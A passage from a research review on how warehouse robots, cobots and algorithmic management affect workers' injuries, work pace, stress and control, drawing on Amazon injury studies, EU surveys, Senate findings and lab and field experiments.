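In that American study, the largest fall was in injuries that led employers to move people to other tasks or restrict their duties. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) found nearly the reverse at Amazon, where warehouse robots were associated with 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more non-severe ones. The study used records from 2016 to 2020 for 141 of the company's fulfilment centres, where workers pick and pack customers' orders.

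An injury counted as severe if the worker missed days of work. According to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025), an account from Greenwood's employer, severe injuries included broken bones and bad falls. Non-severe injuries included sprains, strains and repetitive-motion injuries, which often put people on lighter duties. The fall in severe injuries and the rise in non-severe ones would cancel out only if about two-thirds of all injuries had been severe to begin with. If the share was smaller, total injuries rose.

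The robots took over much of the heavy lifting and long walking, which probably explains the drop in severe injuries. Burtch and colleagues attribute the rise in minor injuries at least partly to a faster pace. In online posts, workers at robotic centres described the job as less exhausting but reported pick rates that were in some cases two to three times higher. The news organisation Reveal found a larger gap, with Amazon expecting workers to handle about 100 items an hour in traditional warehouses and up to 400 in robotic ones (reported in the insurance trade publication Carrier Management, 2020).

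The gap in minor injuries between Amazon's robotic and traditional centres widened around Prime Day and the winter holidays, when orders surge. This is the best evidence for the pace explanation, because the gap should have stayed about the same all year if robots had only changed which tasks people did. Sprains and strains also rose relative to cuts, bruises and fractures, as one would expect if workers were repeating movements too often.

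A faster pace is therefore a likely cause, but probably not the only one. Robots also leave pickers with less varied work, so they use the same muscles more, and busy weeks make this worse. The figures could also partly reflect how managers handle injuries. If robotic centres offered light duties to injured workers who would otherwise have stayed at home, severe injuries would fall and minor ones would rise without anyone being safer. However, that would not easily explain the peaks in busy weeks.

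Simpler comparisons of Amazon's warehouses contradict each other. Marketplace's *Amazon automation could be making some warehouse jobs more dangerous* (2020) reported a rate of serious injuries more than 50% higher at robotic warehouses than at traditional ones between 2016 and 2019. Amazon reports that in 2022 its robotic sites had lower rates of both recordable injuries and injuries that led to time off work. Robotic and traditional sites may differ in age, size and the goods they handle, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the robots. The results may also depend on the definition of "serious", because a count that includes injuries leading to restricted duties could rise even while injuries leading to days at home fall.

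Employers who judge safety by lost working days would see an improvement in these warehouses and miss the growing number of strains. Employers can reduce the strain without removing the robots. Marketplace reported that the US workplace safety agency advised Amazon to rotate workers between jobs and give them an extra break. Amazon tried some rotation but did not introduce it across its network.

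### How much of this applies to cobots

Collaborative robots make up only about 7.5% of the industrial robot market, according to a figure that Umblijs and Østbakken cite. The national and regional studies do not separate them from other robots. The European finding that robots made work more intense covers only the decade to 2005, before modern cobots came on the market.

The findings on pace and strain probably apply to many cobots. Norwegian production workers rarely had direct contact with the robots, so their extra sick leave most likely came from changes to the work around the machines. A cobot can change a worker's tasks and speed in the same way, and more directly if they share a work cycle, as in the gearbox example. This is consistent with EU-OSHA's survey, in which cobot workers reported more intense work than others.

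The injury results are harder to transfer to cobots. Maintenance engineers work on heavy, fast machines that can crush them, whereas makers limit a cobot's speed and force. The damage from job losses depends on how many people an employer replaces, and a cobot that needs a human partner may replace fewer. But studies of caged robots could understate the stress of working with cobots, because they would miss most of the tension people feel when a robot arm moves close to them.

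Repeating the Norwegian study for cobots would require purchase records that distinguish cobots from other robots, linked to sick leave. Kowalski (2025) took a more direct approach in *Unfulfilled*, whose subtitle refers to "the persistence of tough jobs", and studied workers' experiences with cobots in e-commerce fulfilment centres.

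## Does being managed by software make work faster and more stressful?

Workers managed by software tend to have faster and more stressful jobs than other workers, but the average differences are small. They are larger where an employer uses software for several purposes at once, such as tracking people's movements and giving them instructions. Most of the evidence comes from surveys that each worker answered only once, which can't show whether the software sped up the work or employers bought it for jobs that were already fast. It is easier to explain how software could speed up work, and Amazon's warehouses are the best-documented case.

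### How many workers does software manage?

Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions, reports in *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026) that a computer program monitors the performance of 19% of EU employees, allocates tasks to 18% and sets the hours of 10%. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre found higher figures in the AIM-WORK survey, which reached 70,316 people by phone between October 2024 and January 2025. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias et al., 2025) reports that 21% of workers received their tasks automatically and 24% their rosters or shifts.

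The two figures for working hours are far apart, and differences in who took part explain little of the gap. The JRC's figures stay at 21% and 24% when only employees are counted. Eurofound's figures fall by at most two percentage points when the self-employed are included, as in *A new world of work*.

The wording of the questions probably matters more. The JRC asked people whether their rosters or shift hours were "automatically allocated to you via a device". A nurse whose manager writes the rota by hand and posts it in an app could reasonably say yes. Eurofound asked whether a computer program determines people's hours, and the same nurse would probably say no. Eurofound's count is still fairly generous, since *Prevalence of algorithmic management in the EU by sector (%)* (2026) includes everyone who said a program did this to at least "some extent". Managers probably post rotas in apps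 more often than they assign single tasks that way, which may be why the surveys' results are closer for tasks.

The figures on pace depend even more on wording. In AIM-WORK, 5% of workers said that a device automatically determined how fast they had to complete tasks. The 48% mentioned earlier comes from EU-OSHA's *OSH Pulse* (2025), a survey of 25,688 EU workers, which asked whether digital technologies determined the speed or pace of their work. An accountant who hurries to keep up with email could say yes to the EU-OSHA question but no to the AIM-WORK one. In the EU-OSHA survey, 28% said that the technology increased their workload, so at least a fifth of respondents felt paced by it without reporting that it gave them more work.

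| What the software does | Eurofound | AIM-WORK | EU-OSHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets working hours | 10% | 24% | about a quarter (hours or tasks) |
| Allocates tasks | 18% | 21% | about a quarter (hours or tasks) |
| Monitors | 19% (performance) | 37% (working hours) | about a quarter (work and behaviour) |
| Sets the pace | not among its three functions | 5% | 48% |

Totals that combine several functions are harder to interpret. EPRS (2025), a study for the European Parliament, uses Eurofound's survey to report that algorithmic management affects 42.3% of EU workers. But Eurofound's figures for the three functions add up to only 43% of all workers. Unless hardly any workers had more than one function, fewer than 42.3% had at least one, so the total probably counts something broader. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues cite a higher figure from an OECD survey of managers, in which 79% of firms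 in France, Germany, Italy and Spain used such tools, but the list of tools included simple records of working time.

By the narrower measures, algorithmic management is most common in finance, information and communications, and transport. In AIM-WORK, people whose only digital tool at work was a mobile device, such as warehouse pickers with handheld scanners, reported an average of 1.6 of the survey's eight forms of algorithmic management, compared with about one for workers overall. Software set the pace of work for 17% of contact-centre salespeople and 20% of hotel receptionists, though fewer than 200 people in each occupation took part.

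### Which uses of software go with strain?

In Eurofound's survey, employees managed by software reported higher demands of almost every kind, especially the amount of work, time pressure and emotional effort. They were also more likely to have strained jobs, with demands that exceeded their resources. This link was strongest when software did the scheduling and monitoring, and weakest when it allocated tasks.

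Eurofound also examined whether software makes strain more harmful to people who already have it. In simplified form, such a test looks like this:

exhaustion = a × strain + b × software + c × (strain × software)

If c is zero, strain does the same damage with or without the software. If c is positive, the software makes the damage worse, and if c is negative, the software reduces it. Monitoring made the damage worse. Employees who were both monitored and strained had more exhaustion, more conflict between work and family and less engagement with their work than the two effects added together would produce, although Eurofound calls the extra effect small. Task allocation made no difference. Scheduling was slightly protective, but the result was only marginally significant and may be due to chance.

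The two findings on scheduling can both be true. Employees whose hours are set by software are more likely to have a strained job, but they seem to suffer slightly less from the strain than other people with strained jobs. This may be because software makes hours more predictable than a disorganised manager does, but that is a guess.

Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026), researchers at the JRC, reached a different conclusion about which uses of algorithmic management matter most. In the AIM-WORK data, software that directed how people carried out their tasks, or how fast, had the strongest links with less discretion and more intense work. Algorithmic management overall was associated with less autonomy, fewer chances to take a break and more stress, and outcomes tended to be worse for workers who faced more of these practices.

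This contradicts Eurofound less than it seems to, because the two surveys define algorithmic management differently. The JRC treats monitoring, the main suspected cause in Eurofound's survey, as a separate subject. Eurofound's three functions do not include setting the pace, which is the main suspected cause in the JRC's survey. Being told which task comes next is also different from being told how to do it and how quickly. A picker could get each assignment from a scanner and still work at a comfortable speed if the employer allowed enough time.

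### How strong are the links?

Across the EU, being managed by software is very weakly linked with stress. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues report a correlation of 0.03 for software that directs work and −0.01 for software that evaluates it, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. They describe these figures as a first exploration, before adjusting for country, sector or occupation.

However, a minority of workers have clearly worse jobs. About 2% are subject to all four kinds of control that the JRC distinguishes: location tracking, monitoring of computer activity, automated direction and automated evaluation. Their stress was 0.21 standard deviations above the average, and they were among the lowest paid. Workers with only location tracking and automated direction, a combination typical of transport and industry, also tended to report more stress than average. Those with only activity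 monitoring and automated evaluation, mostly office workers, reported slightly less than average. They were better paid, which may have made up for some of the pressure.

In *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work*, Mariscal De Gante Martin, Gonzalez Vazquez and Fernandez Macias (2026) found the harmful associations almost only in Central and Eastern Europe. Results for Western countries were generally neutral, which they credit to labour market institutions that prevent harm. This fits with a Norwegian survey published by FEPS, a European think tank, in which workers with influence over decisions reported fewer bad effects. But factories and warehouses in the east may also do different work, which could explain part of the gap.

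An earlier survey in Spain found a stronger link. In *Gestión algorítmica y estrés laboral* (2025), Martín González and Arroyo Menéndez analysed answers collected from 1,930 workers in 2021 and 2022. They counted 16 uses of software, half of them forms of monitoring. The correlation between this count and stress was 0.17, so the count accounted for about 3% of the variation in stress. Recording people's internet activity had the strongest link of any single use (0.13). Using ratings to allocate work and giving automated instructions had links almost as strong. Recording when people entered and left had the weakest link (0.05).

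Martín González and Arroyo Menéndez then estimated the link between stress and several features of a job at once. Stress was higher with long hours (standardised coefficient 0.15), more algorithmic management (0.12) and complex tasks (0.12), and lower when workers could take breaks (−0.11). All the factors together explained only 12% of the variation in stress.

They conclude that the software is associated with stress mainly because it intensifies work, not because it reduces workers' control. Workers with more algorithmic management more often worked on Sundays, did complex tasks and lacked breaks. People who could not choose the order or method of their work were no more stressed than others. This explanation is plausible, but the data support it only loosely. Sunday work and long hours extend the working week without making each hour harder, and the survey did not directly measure effort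 per hour. The coefficient of 0.12 also remained after they controlled for working hours, Sunday work, task complexity and breaks, so those demands cannot explain it.

Research on electronic monitoring goes back further and includes experiments, in which researchers decide who is monitored. Two reviews from 2022 pooled the results. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*, by Ravid, White and colleagues, combined 94 samples with 23,461 people. It concluded that monitoring increases stress and found no evidence that it improves performance. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance, and counterproductive work behavior*, by Siegel, König and Lazar, found that monitoring had a correlation of 0.11 with stress, −0.10 with job satisfaction and −0.01 with performance.

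A correlation of 0.11 is small but not trivial. If an employer monitored half of a large workforce, the average monitored worker would be more stressed than about 59% of unmonitored workers. The performance figure is perhaps more surprising, because it suggests that monitoring alone does not make people work faster. The pressure to speed up probably comes from what employers do with the measurements.

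### Did the software or the fast job come first?

Suppose a call centre's queues are growing, so its manager buys software that routes and times calls. A month later, a survey finds that its agents are more stressed than those at a quieter call centre without the software. They might have been just as stressed without it, because the queues caused both the stress and the purchase. Comparing workers in the same sector and occupation would not solve this problem, because the two call centres already match on both.

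Workers' own answers may also exaggerate the link, since people who feel harassed may pay more attention to being monitored. Other errors hide harm. Many workers don't know whether a program or a person drew up their schedule. If they guess, some are counted in the wrong group, which makes workers managed by software look more like the comparison group than they are. Workers who found the pace unbearable may already have quit, so the data would miss them. Nobody knows whether these errors outweigh the ones that exaggerate harm, so a weak correlation does not prove that the software is harmless.

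A better study would compare early and later adopters over several years, as the Norwegian researchers did with robots. This would be harder with software, because customs records show when a robot arrives but not when a manager turns on a new feature in a program the company already owns.

### How software takes the slack out of work

Software can speed up work in four steps, which build on one another.

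Software can start to speed up work by removing the time between tasks. Suppose a warehouse picker works from a paper list that takes 15 minutes to complete, then spends 2 minutes walking back to a desk for the next one. A scanner that shows the next item at once saves those 2 minutes. Output rises by 13%, although the picker walks and reaches no faster than before. But the picker loses the walk to the desk, which was a rest and a chance to speak to someone.

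Continuous measurement then makes the remaining slack visible. A supervisor who passes twice an hour sees only a small part of anyone's work, so people can slow down between visits, whereas a scanner records the time of every item. The reviews of monitoring suggest that measurement alone may not make anyone faster, but the employer needs the record to judge each person separately.

With that record, the employer can replace a shared target with individual ones. If a crew of ten has to pick 1,000 items an hour, somebody with a sore back can pick 80 while the others make up the difference. The others can't do that if each person has to pick 100, and anyone who stops to help a colleague falls behind on their own target.

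Penalties push people above the target. Nobody works at exactly the same speed every hour, because some items are heavy and some shelves are badly stocked. Suppose a picker's hourly count has a standard deviation of 10 and the target is 100. A picker who averages exactly 100 will miss the target about half the time. To miss it in only one hour out of 20, they have to average about 116:

average needed = target + 1.645 × standard deviation = 100 + 16

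A supervisor might overlook a slow hour if they know a badly stocked shelf caused it, but a program that issues warnings automatically will not, unless its designers have programmed it to account for such problems. In AIM-WORK, 7% of workers said their shifts could be automatically cancelled or suspended if their rating fell too low.

None of these steps requires artificial intelligence, and an employer can stop after any of them. For example, a warehouse could use scanners to reduce walking and then set a target low enough to leave workers time to rest.

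### Amazon's quotas

Amazon is the best-documented case, partly because of *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), a report by the Senate HELP Committee's majority staff under its chairman, Bernie Sanders. According to the report, Amazon judges its US warehouse workers by three measures: the number of tasks they complete in an hour (their "rate"), the time allowed for each task ("takt time"), and the time when they are not actively completing a task ("time off task", or unknown idle time).

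The three measures limit rest more together than separately. In an invented example, a picker has a target of 100 items an hour, or one every 36 seconds. At 30 seconds per item, the picker reaches 100 in 50 minutes and could rest for 10. If each item must also take no more than 36 seconds, fast picks no longer make up for slow ones. If the software also flags any gap longer than five minutes, it records the 10-minute rest as idle time. The picker can then rest only for a few seconds at a time, like the gearbox worker after the engineer shortened the cycle.

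The committee's staff say that Amazon tracks workers on these measures daily, uses games to push them to go faster, has junior managers audit them and disciplines those who are too slow. Amazon replied that the games are voluntary and that its expectations are reasonable. It says it bases those expectations on each site's actual results for the week, allowing for seasonal changes, and that the vast majority of workers meet them.

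That defence is weak because a target can keep rising even if nearly everyone meets it, as in the earlier warehouse example. Suppose ten pickers work at 80, 85, 90 and so on up to 125 items an hour, and the employer sets each week's target at the rate that nine of them reached the week before. The first target is 85. The slowest picker speeds up from 80 to 86 to be safe, so the next target is 86. The picker who works at 85 is now too slow and speeds up to 87, so the target after that is 87. Nine out of ten pickers meet the target every week, yet it keeps rising, at least until the slowest can go no faster. Amazon has not published enough about its method to show whether this happens in its warehouses, so the example shows only that a high pass rate is not evidence of a comfortable pace.

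The most relevant evidence on penalties comes from Amazon. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the company temporarily gave workers more time off and stopped disciplining those who missed its speed requirements. An internal study, Project Soteria, found that both changes lowered the risk of injury and recommended making them permanent. According to ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns*, the company's leaders refused because the changes might "negatively impact" productivity.

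If Soteria was right, the threat of discipline was making people work in ways that hurt them. Soteria is more informative than a survey because Amazon changed the policy while the workers' jobs stayed much the same. But the pandemic also changed what customers ordered, how many people came to work and how close together they stood, and any of these could have affected injuries. Amazon says its economists examined the study and found it flawed, and that the company never used it. Neither side has published the full data, so outsiders can't check who is right.

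The two sides also disagree about Project Elderwand, a study of back injuries among pickers. The Senate report says the project identified a maximum number of repeated movements, that workers regularly exceeded it, and that Amazon declined to impose the limit. Amazon says the project tested whether forced breaks would slow the pace and reduce muscle and joint injuries, and that the breaks did not work. The Senate report also describes breaks that failed to help. One possible reason is that a short break does little good if the worker has to make up the lost time afterwards.

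Amazon argues more broadly that its deliveries have become faster while its injury rates have fallen. It reports that between 2019 and 2023, injuries needing more than first aid fell by 28% and those leading to time off fell by 75%. It attributes the faster deliveries to keeping goods closer to customers, not to pushing workers harder. This may well be true, but if delivery speed depends on where goods are stored, it is little guide to how fast people pick them, so falling injuries do not show that fast picking is safe. The Senate staff calculated that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023. Amazon disputes the comparison, and injury rates depend on more than pace, as the earlier evidence on robotic warehouses showed.

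The evidence from both sides is selective. The committee heard from nearly 500 workers and interviewed 135 people, but they came forward themselves, and people with bad experiences had more reason to do so. Amazon could have supplied records of targets and discipline for its whole workforce, but it gave the committee 285 documents, nearly half of them training materials for first-aid staff. The company points to a Washington state case in which a judge, after six weeks of testimony, ruled that state regulators had not proved the pace of work was hazardous. Amazon says the ruling survived an appeal. The ruling counts seriously in the company's favour, but it does not establish that the pace is safe.

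The same software can also make the work easier on the body. Amazon says its algorithms now direct workers to pick and store goods between shoulder and mid-thigh height, and that this reduced the cumulative force on the lower back by an average of 5% and on the shoulder by 7%. A higher quota could cancel out this gain, since lifting 5% more often at the new force per lift would return the cumulative force on the lower back to roughly its earlier level.

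Days after the Senate report, the US Department of Labor announced a settlement in which Amazon agreed to take ergonomic measures across its warehouses and pay a $145,000 penalty. That May, Senator Edward J. Markey (2024) and colleagues had introduced a bill that dealt more directly with the speed of work. It would ban dangerous quotas and make companies tell workers which quotas apply to them. Disclosure would at least help settle whether Amazon's targets rise over time, because workers could compare them from month to month.

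### When the software is an assistant

Generative AI assistants may intensify office work even when no one uses them to set targets. In *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (Harvard Business Review, 2026), Ranganathan and Ye describe an eight-month study of a US technology company with about 200 employees. People who used the tools worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and let work spread into more hours of the day, often without being asked. This seems to conflict with AIM-WORK, in which most workers who used AI said it had made their work easier, but both can be true if each task takes less effort and people fill the time they save with more tasks. The eight-month study covers only one technology company, where staff may be unusually keen on new tools, and it can't show how much of the extra work they would have taken on anyway.

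## How much control over their work do people lose?

When a robot or scheduling program leads the work, people usually lose control over the order and timing of their tasks. They may still choose how to do each task, and some systems give them more choice than they had before. In experiments, the same task feels harder when the machine leads, but people mind this much less if the machine also takes on the effort. Across European industries, the average loss of autonomy linked to robots is small, and it affects people who do repetitive tasks.

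### Five kinds of control

Besides order, method, pace and timing, a fifth kind of control matters once a machine is involved, which is the right to refuse its instructions or correct its mistakes. One machine can affect each of these differently. Suppose the gearbox worker used to work alone at a bench, with a total to reach by the end of the day, before the cobot arrived:

| Kind of control | Alone at the bench | Beside the cobot |
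|---|---|---|
| Order | could fit all the bearings first, then all the screws | must finish one gearbox at a time |
| Method | worked with the housing flat on the bench | can have the arm hold it at any height or angle |
| Pace | could work fast in the morning and slowly after lunch | has a 60-second cycle |
| Timing | could pause at any moment | must be ready when the arm arrives |
| Refusing or correcting | could set a faulty housing aside | needs a reject button, if the engineer fitted one |

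The worker has gained some control over method but lost most other control over the work. The engineer could cheaply restore control over pace and timing by adding a pedal that the worker presses to call the next housing, though the order would stay fixed. A questionnaire that covers only whether people feel free in their work would not distinguish between these kinds of control.

### Who leads, and how fast

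The surveys described earlier found that workers directed by software tend to have less discretion, but they can't separate the loss of control from the faster pace that often comes with it. *The effect of human autonomy and robot work pace on perceived workload* (Van Dijk, Baltrusch and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment designed to separate the two. The 20 participants had an average age of 39; 14 had jobs and six were students.

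Each person filled a board with pink and brown tiles together with a two-armed cobot. The board had two rows of six slots, one row for the person and one for the robot, and tiles opposite each other had to match in colour. Before placing a tile, the person counted the letter Ts among the plus signs on its back and turned the tile so that the right answer was on top. A tile with the wrong answer on top did not fit. Everyone completed ten boards in each of three conditions:

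- **Human lead.** The person chose which slot to fill next, and the robot put a matching tile opposite. The person never had to wait for the robot.
- **Fast robot lead.** The robot chose the slot and colour, and the person matched them. The robot worked one tile ahead, so again the person did not have to wait.
- **Slow robot lead.** The robot still chose, but it did not fetch its next tile until the person had placed theirs. This left the person with a short wait each time.

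The arm moved at the same speed throughout, and each board had a fixed 90 seconds. Comparing human lead with fast robot lead therefore shows the effect of who leads, and comparing the two robot-led conditions shows the effect of pace. After each condition, participants rated their workload on the NASA-TLX. In the table, a p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed.

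| Compared with fast robot lead | Human lead | Slow robot lead |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | lower (p < 0.001) | lower (p = 0.026) |
| Time pressure | lower (p = 0.007) | lower (p = 0.008) |
| Physical demand | lower (p = 0.011) | no significant difference |
| Effort | lower (p = 0.03) | no significant difference |
| Frustration | lower (p = 0.032) | no significant difference |
| Time per tile (7.5 seconds in fast robot lead) | 6.8 seconds | 8.5 seconds |

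Leading the task lowered all five ratings, while a slower robot clearly lowered only two. People who led also worked about 9% faster, so working more slowly does not explain why they felt less loaded. With the slower robot, people took longer over each tile and had less time left at the end of each board, but they felt less time pressure. Short waits between tiles may be more restful than one slightly longer wait at the end.

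Some of these results are uncertain. Van Dijk and colleagues counted any p-value below 0.05 as significant, but with five ratings per comparison, one could easily fall below that threshold by chance. Under a stricter threshold of 0.01 (0.05 divided by five), mental demand and time pressure still differ significantly between human lead and fast robot lead, but only time pressure differs significantly between the two robot speeds. People also rated physical demand lower when they led, although they handled the same tiles. This suggests that people who found one part of the task easier rated the other parts as easier too.

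The experiment also changed slightly more than who led. In human lead, the board showed the colour for each slot, so people could ignore the robot. In fast robot lead, they had to watch which tile it placed and where. Some of the benefit of leading may therefore have come from not having to monitor the robot. In a factory, a worker who follows a machine would often have to monitor it too.

Van Dijk and colleagues conclude that employers can let operators start tasks and choose their order without losing much productivity. That is plausible for this task, but the participants kept the time they saved because the cycle was fixed at 90 seconds. An engineer who noticed that people worked faster when they led could shorten the cycle and take that time away.

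### Steering the tool or pressing it down

Control over where a tool goes seems to matter far more to people than control over how hard it presses. Mol, Prendergast and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Fitts' List Revisited*, using a simplified version of blending, in which a mechanic grinds surface damage out of an aircraft engine's fan blade.

The 26 participants held handlebars on a robot arm that carried a rotary tool. A screen beneath the tool showed damage as black rectangles, which faded as the tool pressed on them. Pressing where no damage was left created new damage, as overgrinding a real blade would. Participants did the task in four ways, with the person or the robot controlling the tool's position and the person or the robot controlling its force. When the robot controlled both, the person watched and pressed a button if it strayed. The researchers made it stray at set points.

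| Who did what | Felt autonomy (1 to 21) | Frustration (0 to 100) | Effort (0 to 100) | Usefulness of the system (−2 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person steered and pressed | 20.5 | 24 | 68.5 | 0.18 |
| Person steered, robot pressed | 18.5 | 29 | 50.5 | 1.04 |
| Robot steered, person pressed | 6.5 | 66 | 61 | −0.01 |
| Robot did both, person supervised | 4.5 | 10 | 13 | 0.66 |

(The usefulness scores are averages and the others are medians.)

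People lost 2 points of autonomy when they handed control of the force to the robot and 14 when they handed over the steering. Steering involves choosing which spot to treat next, the path across it and how quickly to move on, so a person who gives it up loses control over the order, method and pace of the work. People also did more damage to the intact surface when they pressed and the robot steered than when the roles were reversed.

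Mol and colleagues suggest that losing control of position frustrated people because autonomy is a basic psychological need, but their own results make this doubtful as a full explanation. Supervisors felt no more autonomous than people who pressed while the robot steered, yet they were the least frustrated of all. Supervisors had little work to do and could stop the robot when it went wrong, whereas the people pressing had to keep pushing, at nearly the effort of manual work, along a path they had not chosen. In Karasek's terms, their job was high-strain and the supervisors' was passive.

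Five trials of less than two minutes each are too short to show whether supervising becomes tedious. Mol and colleagues warn that people might accept the role less over time. They also wrote the autonomy questions themselves and have not fully validated them, but the wording alone is unlikely to explain a drop of 14 points on a 21-point scale.

The task came from visits to the engine workshops of the airline KLM. *Achieving Meaningful Collaboration* (Mol, Peternel and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers showed mechanics there a prototype cobot and changed it in response to their comments. The two resulting designs were a robot that workers could adjust to their own way of doing the job and a simpler mechanical device, with no robot, for one type of blade.

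### Choosing an order or being given one

In *Algorithm as Boss or Coworker?*, Chan, Kyung and colleagues (2023) ran a rare test of control in real work, a randomised field experiment with one of Asia's largest unions of delivery riders. They recruited members who worked for the leading food delivery app and randomly assigned them to three groups. In one group, an algorithm imposed each order. In the second, riders chose from a list of orders that the algorithm recommended. The third group worked without the algorithm.

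Riders who chose orders from a list took longer to deliver than riders who had orders imposed on them, but made more profit. They also reported more autonomy and a greater sense of proficiency than either of the other groups. Riders were randomly assigned to the systems, so these differences can't be explained by more confident or better-paid riders preferring to choose.

Kyung's summary, *Algorithm As Boss Or Coworker?*, gives the direction of these effects but not their size, which matters for deciding whether the benefits of letting riders choose their orders outweigh the drawbacks. The researchers analysed profit per distance travelled, which a rider can raise by turning down long trips. Suppose riders who choose their orders earn 10% more per kilometre but take 15% longer on every delivery over the same distance. They would then earn about 4% less per hour. Customers would also wait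 longer for their food, so the platform might want to impose orders even if riders did better by choosing.

Riders with a list felt more autonomous than riders with no algorithm, probably because having more options is of little use without the time or information to compare them. On the South Korean platform Baedal Minjok (Baemin), the older dispatch method shows an order to many riders at once and gives it to whoever accepts first. Asia Business Daily's *Baemin's 'AI Recommended Dispatch' Reduces Rider Accident Probability by 27.8%* describes riders checking their phones on the road so as not to miss orders. They can in theory pick any order, but they have only a moment to decide while steering a motorbike.

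This kind of choice can be dangerous. In *Trust under Pressure*, Karamshetty, Kyung and colleagues (2025) studied what happened when Baemin introduced an optional system that offers each order to one rider, who can accept or decline it. They estimate that using it cut accident rates by 60%, and by more among less experienced riders. The 27.8% in the newspaper's headline comes from a simpler comparison of riders who did and didn't use the system in the same period. Because the two figures differ so much, the size of the benefit is uncertain.

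*Riders driving at the limit of AI*, an analysis of 175 Korean press articles from 2014 to 2022, takes the opposite view, arguing that AI dispatch deprives riders of the freedom to choose their tasks and drive responsibly. Press interviews are good evidence of what riders resent, but accident records are a better guide to how often they crash. Both accounts could be right about different systems, since riders who can decline orders can avoid unsafe ones. A platform could also let riders choose orders without racing each other for them, for example by showing each rider a private list only when the rider has stopped.

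### Robots and the meaning of work

If machines take away control, workers in industries that adopt many of them should report having less of it. *Robots, Meaning, and Self-Determination* (Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev, 2023) combines surveys of workers in 2010, 2015 and 2021 with data on the growth of industrial robots in 14 industries and 20 European countries. Its autonomy index covers whether workers can choose or change the order, methods and speed of their work. Work counts as meaningful if workers see it as valuable, significant or purposeful. The instrument for robot adoption is adoption in the same industry in the other countries.

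More robots went with less autonomy and less meaning. The best-known figures from the study are a fall of 7.5% in autonomy and 6.8% in meaning if food and drink manufacturers, with 74 robots per 10,000 workers, caught up with carmakers, which have 629. These figures are probably too high. Nikolova and colleagues estimated that a 1% rise in robot adoption lowers autonomy by 0.01%, then multiplied this by 750 because the number of robots would rise by 750%. But their statistical model uses a nearly logarithmic scale, on which each additional robot matters less than the one before. On that scale, the fall in autonomy is much smaller:

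fall in autonomy = 1% × ln(629 ÷ 74) = 2.1%

The same correction reduces the fall in meaning to 1.9%, or about a tenth of a standard deviation on the study's index. This is a small change for such a large increase in robots.

The average loss of autonomy came entirely from workers with repetitive tasks, while people who worked with computers lost none. Brookings' *Robots make your work less meaningful* suggests that these computer users probably control, program or oversee the robots. Some surely do, but others, such as a payroll clerk at a car factory, use computers for unrelated work. The study counted industrial robots by industry, so it can't show whether a particular worker had one nearby.

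The loss of meaning was about the same whatever tasks people did, so even those who kept their autonomy found their work less meaningful. Giving workers back control may therefore not be enough to restore that meaning. In *Robots in the Workplace*, Smids, Nyholm and Berkers list autonomy as one of five aspects of meaningful work, along with purpose, social relationships, using and developing skills, and self-esteem and recognition. They argue that robots can strengthen or weaken each one.

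### When the machine takes over a skill

The same robot can improve some jobs and make others worse. Nikolova and colleagues recount a 2012 case study by Barrett and others of a robot that stored and dispensed medicines in a hospital pharmacy. Pharmacists got the medicines faster and had more time to advise patients. Their assistants had known where every medicine belonged, but now they loaded the robot, which directed where each item went. The assistants lost autonomy and a skill they had been proud of.

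The technicians gained status because the robot often broke down and only they were allowed to fix it. Some assistants also knew how to fix it, but they lost control because of a rule about who could touch the machine. The hospital could have changed that rule without altering the robot.

People may also lose a skill because they stop practising it. Taxi drivers who find their own passengers learn where demand will rise, for instance when a concert ends. *Unintended Consequences of Algorithmic Management* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) followed drivers on a South Korean ride-hailing platform as they joined and left a system that assigned them rides they could not refuse. Drivers responded less well to sudden changes in demand while using the system, and this continued after they left, which suggests a lasting loss of skill.

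However, the drivers also spent less time cruising for passengers and earned more, and both gains continued after they left. If they had lost an important skill, their income should have fallen once they needed it again. They may have found a different way of working that paid better. The harm would be clearer if the platform later cut their pay and they could no longer manage without the platform, but the study did not test this.

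Software can also make workers' skills less valuable even if they keep those skills. Kim, Eom and colleagues (2021) found in *AI Divide versus Inclusion* that when a food delivery platform introduced AI, productivity rose by 6.5% among low-skilled drivers and 5% among middle-skilled drivers, but did not change significantly among highly skilled ones. Knowing the city well therefore gave the experts less of an advantage over other drivers.

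### Do workers want fewer decisions?

Workers might be glad to hand over some decisions, because making them takes effort. Van Dijk and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which people preferred a robot that took more initiative, but there the robot's initiative also brought clear benefits, such as finishing sooner or having to reschedule less. In the tile task, it brought no such benefits, and people found the work easier when they led.

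The blending results fit this pattern. People rated the robot that did everything as more useful than the one that steered while they pressed, although they felt equally powerless with both. They gave the highest rating to the arrangement in which the robot pressed and they steered. So people seem willing to give up decisions in exchange for less work, but they object when the machine makes the decisions and leaves them the work. Warehouse pickers who work with a scanner are in roughly that position.

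None of this shows what people would choose for a whole working life, or that everyone would choose the same. Letting workers decide when to use a system is one way to find out. Baemin's riders can switch AI dispatch on and off. Kyung praises this feature in Asia Business Daily's *Baedal Minjok's AI Dispatch System Ensuring Rider Autonomy*, but notes that some riders trust their own judgement more than the system's routes. Riders do use this freedom. Karamshetty and colleagues found that riders who had an accident while using the system were less likely to use it afterwards, unless they already had a lot of experience with it.

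Riders may also accept help with one kind of decision but resist losing control over another. Baemin tested an app called Roadrunner that made riders book their shifts in advance instead of logging in when they liked. The company said its data proved the app's benefits, but riders protested outside its headquarters in November 2025 over unstable income and losing the ability to choose their hours, according to Asia Business Daily's *Baemin's 'Roadrunner' Faces Divided Opinions*. In April 2026, after talks with a riders' union, the company dropped advance booking, according to Asia Business Daily's *Baemin Abolishes "Roadrunner" Schedule Request Feature*.

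## When do workers trust the machine and the employer who installed it?

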